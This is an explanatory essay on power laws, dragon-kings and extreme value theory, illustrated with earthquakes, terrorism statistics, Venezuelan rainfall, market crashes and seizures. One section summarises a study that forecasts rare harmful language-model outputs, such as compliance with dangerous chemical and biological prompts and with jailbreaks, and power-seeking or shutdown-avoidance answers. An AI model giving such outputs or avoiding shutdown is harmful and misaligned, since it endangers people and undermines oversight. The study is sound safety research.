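# Can fitted trends predict extreme events that have a different cause? Power laws, dragon-kings and forecasts of AI progress

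## Two kinds of fitted trend, and what counts as an extreme event

Extrapolation means fitting a curve to past observations and using it to estimate values beyond them. Seismologists extrapolate to estimate how often a very large earthquake will strike a region that has recorded only smaller ones. Insurers do the same for catastrophic losses, and technology forecasters for the capabilities of AI systems. All of them assume that the causal process that generated the recorded data will also generate future data. Dragon-king theory deals with cases where this assumption fails. The physicist Didier Sornette, long at ETH Zurich, developed it from the late 1990s onward to describe extreme events whose cause is not fully present in the smaller events of the same record.

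### A distribution of sizes and a curve over time

The word "trend" can refer to a distribution of sizes or to a curve over time. To get a distribution, a researcher measures many separate events or things, such as earthquakes, insurance claims or cities, and calculates what share exceeds a given size. Shuffling the list of measurements doesn't change the distribution. A curve over time tracks a single quantity, such as the world's population or the length of the tasks that the best AI system can complete. The order of the observations matters for a curve, and there is only one history to fit.

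The word "exponential" has nearly opposite meanings in the two settings. In an exponential distribution, every fixed addition to the size divides the share of still larger events by the same factor. If one claim in ten exceeds $1 million, one in a hundred exceeds $2 million and one in a thousand exceeds $3 million, so enormous claims practically never occur. In exponential growth, the quantity is multiplied by the same factor over every fixed interval of time, so it soon becomes enormous. Both produce a straight line on a graph with one logarithmic axis, which makes them even easier to confuse.

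### The power law

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds the largest and rarest events. Some tails thin out much faster than others. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, illustrates this with height and wealth. The chance that someone is twice as tall as you is essentially zero, but for most people the chance that someone is twice as rich is considerable, and there are also people ten or a hundred times as rich. He calls distributions like that of height "mild" and distributions like that of wealth "wild".

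The standard wild distribution is the power law:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−μ), for x of at least x_min

The left side is the probability that an event is larger than x. The law holds from x_min upward. The tail exponent μ sets how fast the tail falls, so a smaller μ means more very large events. The table gives the probability of exceeding various sizes under two power laws and, for contrast, under an exponential distribution scaled to match the μ = 1 column at ten times x_min.

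| Size, in multiples of x_min | Power law, μ = 1 | Power law, μ = 2 | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^111 |

In either power-law column, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the probability by 10^(−μ), whatever the starting size, a property called scale invariance. City sizes in many countries follow a power law with μ close to 1, so about one in ten towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants has more than 100,000, and about one in ten of those has more than a million. A power law has no typical size, whereas an exponential distribution does, and nearly all of its probability lies within a few multiples of that size. If a power law with μ = 1 and an exponential distribution give the same probability at ten times the minimum size,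 they differ by a factor of a billion at a hundred times the minimum.

Measured exponents vary widely. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives values of about 0.4 for the intensity of wars, 2/3 for the seismic moment of Californian earthquakes (a measure roughly proportional to energy), 1.5 for the revenues of top Hollywood films and 3 for daily returns of the Dow Jones index. An exponent of 2/3 means that earthquakes above ten times a given moment are about a fifth as frequent as those above the moment itself. For daily price moves, with an exponent of 3, the equivalent fraction is a thousandth. The variance of a pure power law is infinite if the exponent μ is below 2, and the mean is also infinite if μ is 1 or below. When the mean is infinite, an average over past events depends mostly on the largest event in the record.

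### From one line to one mechanism

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula turns the power law into a straight line with slope −μ, which is easy to extend once μ is known. On what Sornette describes as the standard view, small and large events belong to the same distribution because they lie on the same line, and this suggests that the same mechanism produced them. By this reasoning, a great earthquake is a small one that happened to keep growing. Its first moments would be no different from those of the thousands of ruptures that die out at once, so a forecaster would have no warning sign to look for.

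The physicist Per Bak developed the best-known model of this view, self-organized criticality. In this model, a slowly driven system settles, without outside tuning, into a state where the next small disturbance may set off a response of any size. The textbook case is a sandpile that receives one grain at a time. The sizes of its avalanches follow a power law, and the grain that starts a giant avalanche looks like every other grain.

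Even leaving exceptional events aside, a researcher cannot tell from the straight line which mechanism is at work. In his 2007 survey, Sornette lists fourteen families of mechanisms that produce power laws, and he considers many claims to have found self-organized criticality in such data unwarranted. One mechanism on the list connects the two kinds of trend. Suppose many copies of a quantity grow exponentially at rate g, and each has a constant chance λ per unit of time of being observed, at which point its growth ends. The observed sizes then follow a power law with μ = λ/g, although the process does not involve self-organized criticality. Sornette disagrees with the standard view about whether the straight line at least shows that only one mechanism is at work.

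### Paris and the "king"

His simplest counterexample is Paris. In their 1998 paper *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, Laherrere and Sornette ranked the French urban areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They defined each area as continuously built-up land, with no gap between buildings wider than 200 metres, because administrative boundaries would have distorted the sizes. On their plot, every city except Paris lies close to a straight line over a roughly hundredfold range of ranks. Paris, at rank 1, is far above the line. They called this the "king" effect, after monarchs who are richer than the distribution of wealth among their subjects would imply. China and India stand out in the same way among the populations of countries.

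According to Sornette, Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities imply, and the reason is political. Ordinary cities grow roughly in proportion to their size, which by itself tends to produce a power law with μ near 1. Paris grew this way too, but centuries of centralized government also kept increasing its role in the country and so its attraction. A forecaster who fitted a line to every French city except Paris would have found a good fit but badly underestimated the size of Paris.

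Sornette later added "dragon" to "king" to stress that such an event is a different kind of animal. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) define dragon-kings as events that result from amplifying mechanisms that are not necessarily fully active for the rest of the population. Events of that size are therefore larger or more frequent than the distribution of the others implies. Sornette and his colleagues first called them outliers, but dropped the word because statisticians often discard outliers as errors, and a dragon-king may be the most informative point in the data. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) also distinguishes dragon-kings from "characteristic" earthquakes, which recur at similar size on one segment of a fault. A dragon-king owes its size to unique physical feedbacks and may span several faults.

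The evidence for Paris depends partly on the fitted curve. The line in the 1998 plot is a stretched exponential, P(X > x) = exp(−(x/x_0)^c), with c = 0.18, not strictly a power law. Its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, which makes a giant city look more anomalous. Sornette responds that with c this small, the curve is close to a power law with μ near 1.

More generally, power laws themselves can produce large gaps at the top. Sornette and Ouillon pass on a warning from the geophysicists Ian Main and Mark Naylor that the largest draw from a power law is sometimes ten or more times the second largest. For a pure power law, the largest value exceeds r times the second largest with probability r^(−μ), however many values there are. With μ = 1, a gap of at least tenfold therefore appears in about one sample in ten, and someone who looked through fifty countries would expect to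 find about five such gaps without any special mechanism. Sornette and Ouillon report that Paris still counts as a dragon-king under a statistical test designed for the purpose, while no German city does. But the case for Paris depends at least as much on what historians know about French centralization as on how far Paris lies above the fitted line.

### Dragon-kings and black swans

The best-known rival idea is the black swan, which the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. A black swan is a high-impact event that past experience gave no reason to expect and that people afterwards explain as though it had been predictable. Taleb advises limiting the damage such events can do instead of trying to forecast them.

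*Prediction* (2010) presents the dragon-king as a direct refutation of the claim that black swans characterize most systems. It argues that the amplifying mechanism, such as positive feedback, is active only for a time. During that time the system behaves differently, and someone monitoring the right quantity may notice before the extreme event. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) describes this as a shift from prophecy to diagnosis. A competent doctor cannot name the day a patient will fall ill, but recognizes the symptoms and risk factors that call for treatment.

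Although a separate cause makes advance warning possible, it doesn't guarantee it. When a terrorist attack makes share prices fall, the fall has a separate cause, but no pattern in earlier prices would have predicted it. Sornette's argument depends on the stronger claim that the special mechanism builds up inside the system, slowly and visibly enough to measure, and this has to be shown case by case. Sornette and Ouillon also object that the black swan view is dangerous, because nobody can be held responsible for a pure surprise. That is a reason to hope that dragon-kings are common, but it isn't evidence that they are.

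The boundary between black swans and dragon-kings is disputed. Sornette associates the black swan with the tail of a power law, where giant events come from the same mechanism as smaller ones. For Taleb, replacing a thin-tailed distribution with a power law turns black swans grey, because the model now gives giant events a realistic probability. His "grey swan" is a rare but conceivable extreme event that people can model to some extent. This includes both a huge earthquake drawn from a known power law and a dragon-king whose mechanism researchers understand.

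Taleb also defines a black swan relative to the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for most of the world but not for the people who planned them. Several commentators called COVID-19 a black swan, but Taleb disagreed, since a global pandemic was bound to happen eventually. A dragon-king, by contrast, is defined by how it came about, regardless of who expected it. An event can therefore be both. A crash in which selling causes more selling is a dragon-king because of that mechanism, and it is also a black swan for a bank whose risk model omits this feedback. For a forecaster, the label matters less than whether the available data contain any trace of the mechanism.

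### What a fit can know about another cause

A small calculation shows that that trace can be missing entirely. Suppose that 999 events in a thousand follow a power law with μ = 2, and that one in a thousand comes from a second mechanism whose events always exceed 100 times x_min. The power law alone puts the chance of exceeding that size at 1 in 10,000, but the true chance is about 11 in 10,000. A record of 500 events has a 61% probability of containing nothing from the second mechanism. The power law will then fit the record well but underestimate the chance of such large events by a factor of about eleven. A better estimate of μ would not help, because it gives no information about the share of events that come from the second mechanism.

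Curves over time have a similar weakness. A change of regime is a point after which a different mechanism governs the quantity, so the old fit no longer applies. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, a proposal for monitoring news flows, therefore argues that extending the past trend is not enough, and that an observer should try to detect that the mechanism itself has changed. The old trend is still needed as a baseline for detecting any departure from it.

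Extrapolation can sometimes still help predict an event with a different cause, because the second mechanism may already have produced a few events in the record, or may have contributed weakly to the growth for years before it took over. To find out when a fit is informative in this way, we can compare the largest events with a line fitted to all the others, where records are long enough, and look at forecasts published before the mechanism changed.

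## Fitting a tail and extrapolating it to larger events

The oldest way to fit a power law is to draw a histogram on two logarithmic axes and run a regression line through it. Vilfredo Pareto did this with wealth data at the end of the nineteenth century, and the method is still common, but it can be badly wrong. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 values from a power law with a known tail exponent, μ = 1.5, and tried to recover it. (They report the exponent of the probability density, α = μ + 1, so their figures are larger by one.) Regression on the histogram gave 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins of increasing width. The stated uncertainty on the 0.39 was only 0.05, so the output would not have alerted a user to the error. Extrapolating from that estimate would imply that one event in six exceeds a hundred times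 the minimum size, when the true share is one in a thousand.

### Estimating the exponent and checking the fit

Clauset and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For a power law the answer is a short formula:

μ = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), with a standard error of about μ/√n

The sum runs over the n events at or above the threshold x_min. For five events at 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 times the threshold, the natural logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.68, so μ is 5/4.68, or 1.07, with a standard error of 0.48. For the 10,000 synthetic values, the formula gave a μ of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.02.

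The threshold matters because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. If it is too low, small events that follow a different distribution distort the exponent, and if it is too high, few events remain to fit. Clauset and colleagues fit μ above each candidate threshold and measure the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. The choice of threshold can also determine which events look like outliers. An earlier study of insured losses had classed Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake as outliers, but when Janczura and Weron (2011) fitted only the tail in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, neither event stood out.

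The formula returns an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law, so the fit needs a test. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one and counts how many have a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if fewer than one in ten do. A small sample often passes because it has too few data points to rule out a power law.

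The last check compares the power law with rivals. The usual ones are:

- the lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve
- the exponential
- the stretched exponential
- a tapered power law, which an exponential factor eventually cuts off.

A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under each fitted distribution, but it often can't tell which distribution fits better. Clauset and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 24 data sets that other researchers had believed followed power laws. They found that some were consistent with a power law and ruled it out for others. Even where the data were consistent, they say only that the data don't contradict the hypothesis.

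### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a fifty-year record contains 100 events above the threshold and the estimate of μ is 1.5. The standard error is 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. In another fifty years like these, the expected number of events larger than k times the threshold is n·k^(−μ). The table gives the results for k = 100. Its last column gives the return period, the average time between events at least that large.

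| Assumed tail | Expected events above 100 times the threshold | Chance of at least one in fifty years | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, μ = 1.2 | 0.40 | 33% | about 125 years |
| Power law, μ = 1.5 | 0.10 | 10% | 500 years |
| Power law, μ = 1.8 | 0.025 | 2.5% | about 2,000 years |
| Exponential, same mean as μ = 1.5 | 3 × 10^−20 | practically zero | over 10^21 years |

Extrapolating further increases the uncertainty. Changing μ by two standard errors multiplies or divides the expected number of events above k times the threshold by k^(2μ/√n). Here that factor is 2 at ten times the threshold, 4 at a hundred times and 8 at a thousand times. Reducing the factor of 4 to 1.15 would take 10,000 events instead of 100.

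This interval covers only the sampling error in μ and assumes that the power law continues. Suppose instead that some physical limit tapers the tail, so that the probability of exceeding 100 times the threshold is about a third of what the power law gives. An analyst with a sample of 100 events has almost no chance of detecting the taper, because the sample will probably contain no events above 30 times the threshold, and even at that size the taper lowers the probability by only a quarter. Yet at 1,000 times the threshold, the taper makes the probability more than 20,000 times smaller. A forecaster who reports a single interval from a single distribution leaves out this uncertainty about the tail's shape.

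Return periods are also easy to misread. Belzile and Davison (2020) point out in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* that the chance of at least one exceedance during a period as long as the return period is about 63%, so a "500-year event" won't necessarily happen once every 500 years.

### Why tails have standard shapes

So far the power law has been a guess that the data fail to contradict. Extreme value theory gives a better reason for choosing a particular family of curves. It does for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take independent draws from almost any smooth distribution, keep only those above a threshold u, and look at how far they exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

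P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with μ = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the quantity cannot exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. An analyst who fits this formula can use the data to choose among the three cases instead of assuming a power law. A parallel result, dating back to work by Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, covers the largest value in each year or other block of time. Its ξ = 0 case is the Gumbel distribution, which has long been popular with hydrologists.

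The generalised Pareto distribution also keeps the same ξ above any higher threshold, which justifies extending it beyond the data. So if estimates of ξ keep changing as the threshold rises, the data haven't settled into the limiting shape.

In its basic form, the theory assumes that events are independent. Heavy rain often falls on several days in a row, so analysts commonly keep only the largest value in each cluster. The theory also assumes that every event comes from the same unchanging distribution. Its result is a limit that a real threshold only approximates, so Belzile and Davison write that extrapolations far beyond the data will inevitably be biased. In their simulations with 20 to 50 exceedances, the usual estimate of ξ also tended to be too low, and extrapolating too far from that estimate tends to underestimate the size of extreme events.

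The theorem still holds when the data mix events from two mechanisms. Above a high enough threshold, the mechanism with the heavier tail dominates, and the excesses take the shape of its tail. But that threshold may be higher than any event on record, in which case the fitted ξ describes the mechanism with the lighter tail.

### An attack as deadly as 9/11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. The next deadliest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack the size of 9/11 was improbable, given the other attacks. They fitted the tail of the data without 9/11 and found that attacks with at least ten deaths followed a power law with μ of about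 1.4.

To account for uncertainty in the fit, they made 10,000 new lists by sampling attacks from the real list with replacement. They refitted the tail to each list, calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, and averaged the results. With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be that large. Over some 13,000 attacks, this gives a 30% chance of at least one.

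| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The likelihood ratio test did not distinguish among the three shapes. The probabilities they give still agree to within a factor of about three, largely because the extrapolation is short. The 9/11 attack was five to six times as deadly as the largest attack left in the data. Clauset and Woodard found a similar probability using only events from before 9/11. An analyst in the late 1990s could therefore have estimated a realistic probability for an attack far deadlier than any on record.

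The estimate varies more than the table shows. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon, the overall chance rose to 56%, with an interval of 34–84%. International attacks alone had an exponent of only 0.93. Pooling different kinds of events can therefore change the estimate as much as the choice of distribution does, even when the pooled data pass a goodness-of-fit test.

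The forecasts for 2012–2021 depend even more on how many deadly attacks happen each year, which a fit to attack sizes can't determine. The number rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more stayed near 8%. With 400 attacks a year, the three models put the chance of another 9/11-sized attack within the decade at 4–12%. With 2,000 a year it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 a year it was 64–94%. The outcome of one decade also couldn't do much to show whether 19% or 46% was the better forecast.

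The journal published several responses alongside the paper. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from previous history alone. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that discussants also questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and identically distributed. Clauset and Woodard concede that an unchanging process is unlikely in the long run. They also suggest that large and small attacks may not have fundamentally different causes, but their figures support this only weakly. An 11–35% chance of an attack as large as 9/11 means that its size alone is not evidence of a separate cause. However, an attack with a separate cause could still happen to be a size consistent with the others.

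### Rare outputs of language models

Forecasters are in a better position when they control how the data are generated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, applies extreme value theory to such a case. A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts before release, after which users send it billions. If one prompt in a million reliably gets the model to give dangerous instructions, the developer's test will almost certainly include no such prompt, but users will almost certainly send some.

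Jones and colleagues solve this by measuring the probability that the model complies with each test prompt, called the "elicitation probability", p. A model that refuses a request might still comply if asked again, and researchers can measure p even when it is tiny. Even prompts that caused no harm in testing therefore get a number, and the most dangerous prompts form a tail. Jones and colleagues convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, which is the ξ = 0 case of the theory, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

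On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so a developer who has not seen any failures can forecast 10^−4.5 for the worst in 10,000 and about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

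For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. As a baseline, they fitted a lognormal to −log p for all the test prompts, not just the worst ten. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

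| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 test prompts | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The average error was fiftyfold, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false security. The tail fit underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. The baseline did worse because ordinary prompts, which make up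 most of the sample, largely determined its shape.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although these answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

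The extrapolation worked because the test and "deployment" prompts came from the same generator and the model didn't change between them, so the assumptions of independence and a fixed distribution held by construction. This limits how far the result carries over to other problems. For example, an attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) adds prompts from a different distribution, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They also extrapolated by no more than a factor of a thousand. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, twice as far on logarithmic axes as anything they checked, although they argue that billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on those axes.

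### The Venezuelan rain of December 1999

Rain gauge records have no such control. At Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela, about 140 mm of rain fell on the wettest day between 1961 and November 1999. In mid-December 1999, 120, 410.4 and 290 mm fell on three consecutive days. The resulting floods and debris flows killed around 30,000 people.

*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that earlier assessments using simple methods gave no particular cause for concern. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the yearly maxima showed no obvious problems, but this was weak reassurance because the Gumbel tends to look adequate on short rainfall records. Koutsoyiannis, in *A critical review of probability of extreme rainfall*, reports that longer records show it can seriously underestimate the largest falls, although it works well for return periods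 of five to ten years.

After the disaster, several statisticians calculated how rare a day with 410.4 mm of rain should have been. The table lists their return periods and the chance each implies of at least one such day in 39 years, the length of the daily record.

| Data and method | Return period | Chance in 39 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maxima up to 1998 | 18 million years | 2 in a million |
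| Daily totals, with separate seasons and parameter uncertainty | 150 years | 23% |
| Wettest 3% of days, without December 1999 | 600 years | 6% |
| Wettest 1% of days, without December 1999 | 30 million years | 1 in a million |
| Wettest 3% of days, with December 1999 | 65 years | 45% |
| Wettest 1% of days, with December 1999 | 300 years | 12% |

The 150-year figure comes from Coles and Pericchi. They used every day with rainfall above a fairly low threshold instead of one value per year, and they treated mid-November to April separately from the rest of the year. They also averaged over the possible values of the parameters instead of using only the best estimate. Averaging tends to raise the probability of an extreme event, because heavier tails add more to the average than lighter ones subtract. In the worked example above, the best estimate was 0.10 expected events, and the average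 over the three exponents was 0.17. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (Coles, Pericchi and Sisson, 2003) also fully accounted for uncertainty and modeled the seasons, and it concluded that the rain was extreme but not implausible given the historical evidence.

The last four rows come from *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010), which fitted generalised Pareto distributions to daily rainfall from December to April. Without the disaster in the data, moving the threshold from the wettest 3% of days to the wettest 1% raised the estimated return period from 600 years to 30 million. The estimate of ξ fell from 0.27, which implies a power law with μ of about 3.7, to −0.03, which implies a hard maximum. Each estimate of ξ had a standard error of 0.14, and neither fit looked poor on the standard diagnostic plots. Statisticians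 usually prefer the higher threshold because the theory holds better there, but here it gave the absurd return period.

Süveges and Davison suggest that the record mixes several types of storm. Convective storms, cold fronts and winds forced up over mountains all bring rain, and each may have its own tail. They propose that a frequent type with a light tail supplies most of the days near the wettest 1%, while a rarer type with a heavy tail usually brings more modest totals but occasionally an enormous one. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed much of the evidence about the rarer type. They infer this mixture from the unstable estimates and did not sort individual storms by type, but they report that a more detailed model of how the wet days cluster also suggests a mixture.

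There was evidence of larger storms outside the daily series. Belzile and Davison cite reports that floods in February 1951 brought 282 mm to Maiquetía over consecutive days, and that a station in the nearby mountains recorded 529 mm in one day. An analyst couldn't just add a mountain reading to the airport's record, but it did mean that the region could produce far more rain in a day than the daily series' maximum of 140 mm.

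The 150-year figure is less impressive than it looks, because Coles and Pericchi chose their methods after the disaster, and Süveges and Davison found that the estimates were unstable at a threshold as low as theirs. The instability is more useful to a forecaster than the figure, because it was already present in data that ended in April 1999. An analyst who tried several thresholds then would have obtained return periods ranging from centuries to tens of millions of years. The reasonable conclusion would have been that the airport's record could not rule out a catastrophe, and that planners should look for older records and ask meteorologists what kinds of storm reach that coast.

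### Extrapolating other natural hazards

*Black swans, power laws, and dragon-kings* (Sachs et al., 2012) examines whether extrapolating a power law can give the probability of extreme earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, landslides, wildfires and floods. Sachs and colleagues stress that dragon-kings matter in practice because hazard assessment relies so widely on fitted power laws.

They also ran computer models, in which the experimenter can change one condition and generate as many events as needed, unlike in nature. One model represents a fault as a row of blocks, connected by springs, that stick and slip as they are dragged over a surface. According to Sornette and Ouillon's summary, the largest slips grow as the springs become stiffer, and with very stiff springs, slips that involve the whole system lie clearly above the power law that still describes the smaller ones. Models of forest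 fires likewise produce far more system-wide fires than extrapolating from the smaller fires would predict.

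## How the largest events can have a cause of their own

In the model of blocks and springs, stiffer springs are enough to produce system-wide slips. So the separate cause of a dragon-king can be that the parts that produce ordinary events interact more strongly than usual. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) lists several mechanisms of this kind. It also lists shocks from outside, such as the meteorite that hit the Earth 66 million years ago, but these fit badly with its description of dragon-kings as events that a system generates itself. Sornette's examples from markets, brains and materials involve three of the internal mechanisms: dependence between successive losses, synchronisation, and damage that causes further damage.

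### Losses that come in runs

Sornette illustrates dependence with a three-day stock market crash. By his figures, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares, falls by 10% in one day about once every four years. A year has about 250 trading days, so the probability of such a fall on any given day is about 1 in 1,000. If each day were independent of the last, three in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion, and a three-day crash of roughly 30% would happen about once in 4 million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes at least that large within a few decades.

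The 1 in 1,000 figure may be accurate, but multiplying it by itself is a mistake because one large fall makes another more likely. The table keeps the daily probability at 1 in 1,000 and changes only the chance that a second 10% fall follows the first.

| Chance of another 10% fall the next day | Chance that three in a row begin on a given day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent days) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 4 million years |
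| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 400 years |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 9,000 | 36 years |

Days with a 10% fall are equally common in all three rows, so an analyst could not tell which row applied even from a perfect fit to the distribution of daily returns.

Sornette argues that the usual practice of analysing crashes day by day splits one large loss into several smaller ones. He therefore measures drawdowns, the total loss from a peak to the next trough, however many days it takes. Shuffling the daily returns would leave their distribution unchanged but break up the runs of losses, so drawdowns contain information that the distribution of daily returns lacks. No dragon-king is apparent in a century of daily returns on the Dow Jones index. But in about twenty years of Nasdaq drawdowns, a single curve with a tail slightly fatter than an exponential fits about 99% of them, and a few others, including the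 crashes of October 1987 and April 2000, lie well above it. Li and colleagues estimate that extreme drawdowns are 10 to 100 times as frequent as the curve for ordinary drawdowns implies.

This doesn't yet establish a separate mechanism, because ordinary markets have memory too. *Prediction* notes that turbulence dies down slowly after a burst of large price moves, much as aftershocks do. A single process with that property would also produce longer runs of losses than independent days would. The 4-million-year figure is therefore weak evidence for a separate mechanism, since it only rules out independence. The comparison with ordinary drawdowns is fairer, because they already include the effects of the market's usual memory, but its result depends on the fitted curve. Sornette and Ouillon report that Janczura and Weron found no outliers among the Nasdaq drawdowns when they fitted only the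 largest 10%.

What happened before the crashes is better evidence for a separate cause. Johansen and Sornette found that about two thirds of the outlying drawdowns were stock market crashes that followed large bubbles. Sornette names several feedbacks that could make one day's loss lead to more selling the next day, including imitation among investors and portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as their price falls.

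### Units that release together

Many systems consist of units that load slowly and release quickly once they reach a threshold. Physicists call these units threshold oscillators. Tectonic plates moving a few centimetres a year strain a locked fault for hundreds or thousands of years, and then the fault slips by metres within seconds. A neuron builds up voltage and then fires. *Prediction* counts investors as a looser example, because they wait and then trade.

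The behaviour of a collection of these units depends largely on coupling and heterogeneity. Coupling is how strongly one unit's release pushes its neighbours towards their thresholds. Heterogeneity is how much the units differ, for instance in their natural rhythms. When a unit releases and its neighbours differ widely, few of them are close to their thresholds, so the cascade soon stops. If the push is strong compared with the differences, most of the neighbours release as well. They then all start loading again from the same low point and approach their thresholds together, which makes another joint release easier.

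Sornette and his colleagues summarise the outcomes in a phase diagram, which shows how the system behaves at each combination of coupling and heterogeneity. The table follows Li and colleagues' account of the diagram.

| Coupling compared with heterogeneity | What the units do | Sizes of the events |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Release almost independently | Noise without large cascades |
| Intermediate | Set off cascades | Power law, if the system is self-organized critical |
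| Stronger | Set off cascades, with occasional bursts in which nearly all release together | Roughly a power law, plus system-wide events |
| Very strong | Release in step | Regular events of a characteristic size |

Dragon-kings belong to the row marked "stronger". Li and colleagues describe them as failed attempts by the system to synchronise completely.

*Prediction* gives a model, originally by Gil and Sornette, in which changing one ratio moves the system from one row to another. The ratio compares how fast a local instability grows with how fast the resulting stress spreads out and relaxes. When relaxation is faster, the avalanches follow a power law. When growth is faster, avalanches as large as the whole system appear, while the smaller ones still roughly follow a power law, but with a larger exponent. Because the larger exponent makes the line steeper, extrapolating from the smaller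 avalanches gives system-wide ones a lower probability when they have in fact become more common.

The diagram is qualitative. It shows the direction in which stronger coupling moves a system, but the boundaries between regimes depend on the details of each system, so it can't show how close a particular market or fault is to the next regime. The rows may also overlap, because *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (2023) reports dragon-kings within self-organized critical systems, with a lower risk when the system dissipates more energy and the outside driving is smoother.

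### Seizures at low and high doses

Researchers can strengthen coupling in a brain, which they can't do between the faults of California. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) first compared 16,032 seizures, recorded directly from the brains of 60 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, with 81,977 earthquakes from southern California. They defined a seizure's energy as its peak intensity multiplied by its duration. Seizure energies approximately followed a power law with μ of about 2/3, statistically indistinguishable from the exponent for the earthquakes.

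Many mechanisms produce power laws, so Osorio and colleagues did not treat this match as proof of a shared mechanism. They used the phase diagram to predict that if a drug strengthened the coupling between neurons, seizures of a characteristic size would appear alongside the power law. They gave 19 rats a convulsant, 3-mercaptopropionic acid, at the highest concentration the animals could survive. The distribution of seizure energies still contained a power law, but it also had a "shoulder", an excess of large seizures above the straight line. The distribution of intervals between the starts of seizures had a peak at around 13 seconds, which means the seizures had become partly periodic. Sornette reports that in 9 other rats given relatively low doses, the energies followed a power law without the shoulder.

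This evidence is unusually direct because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and the predicted excess appeared. However, they used dose as a stand-in for coupling, which they did not measure, and they did not vary heterogeneity. The criteria for a seizure also differed between the human and rat recordings, so the comparison between doses is more reliable than the one between species.

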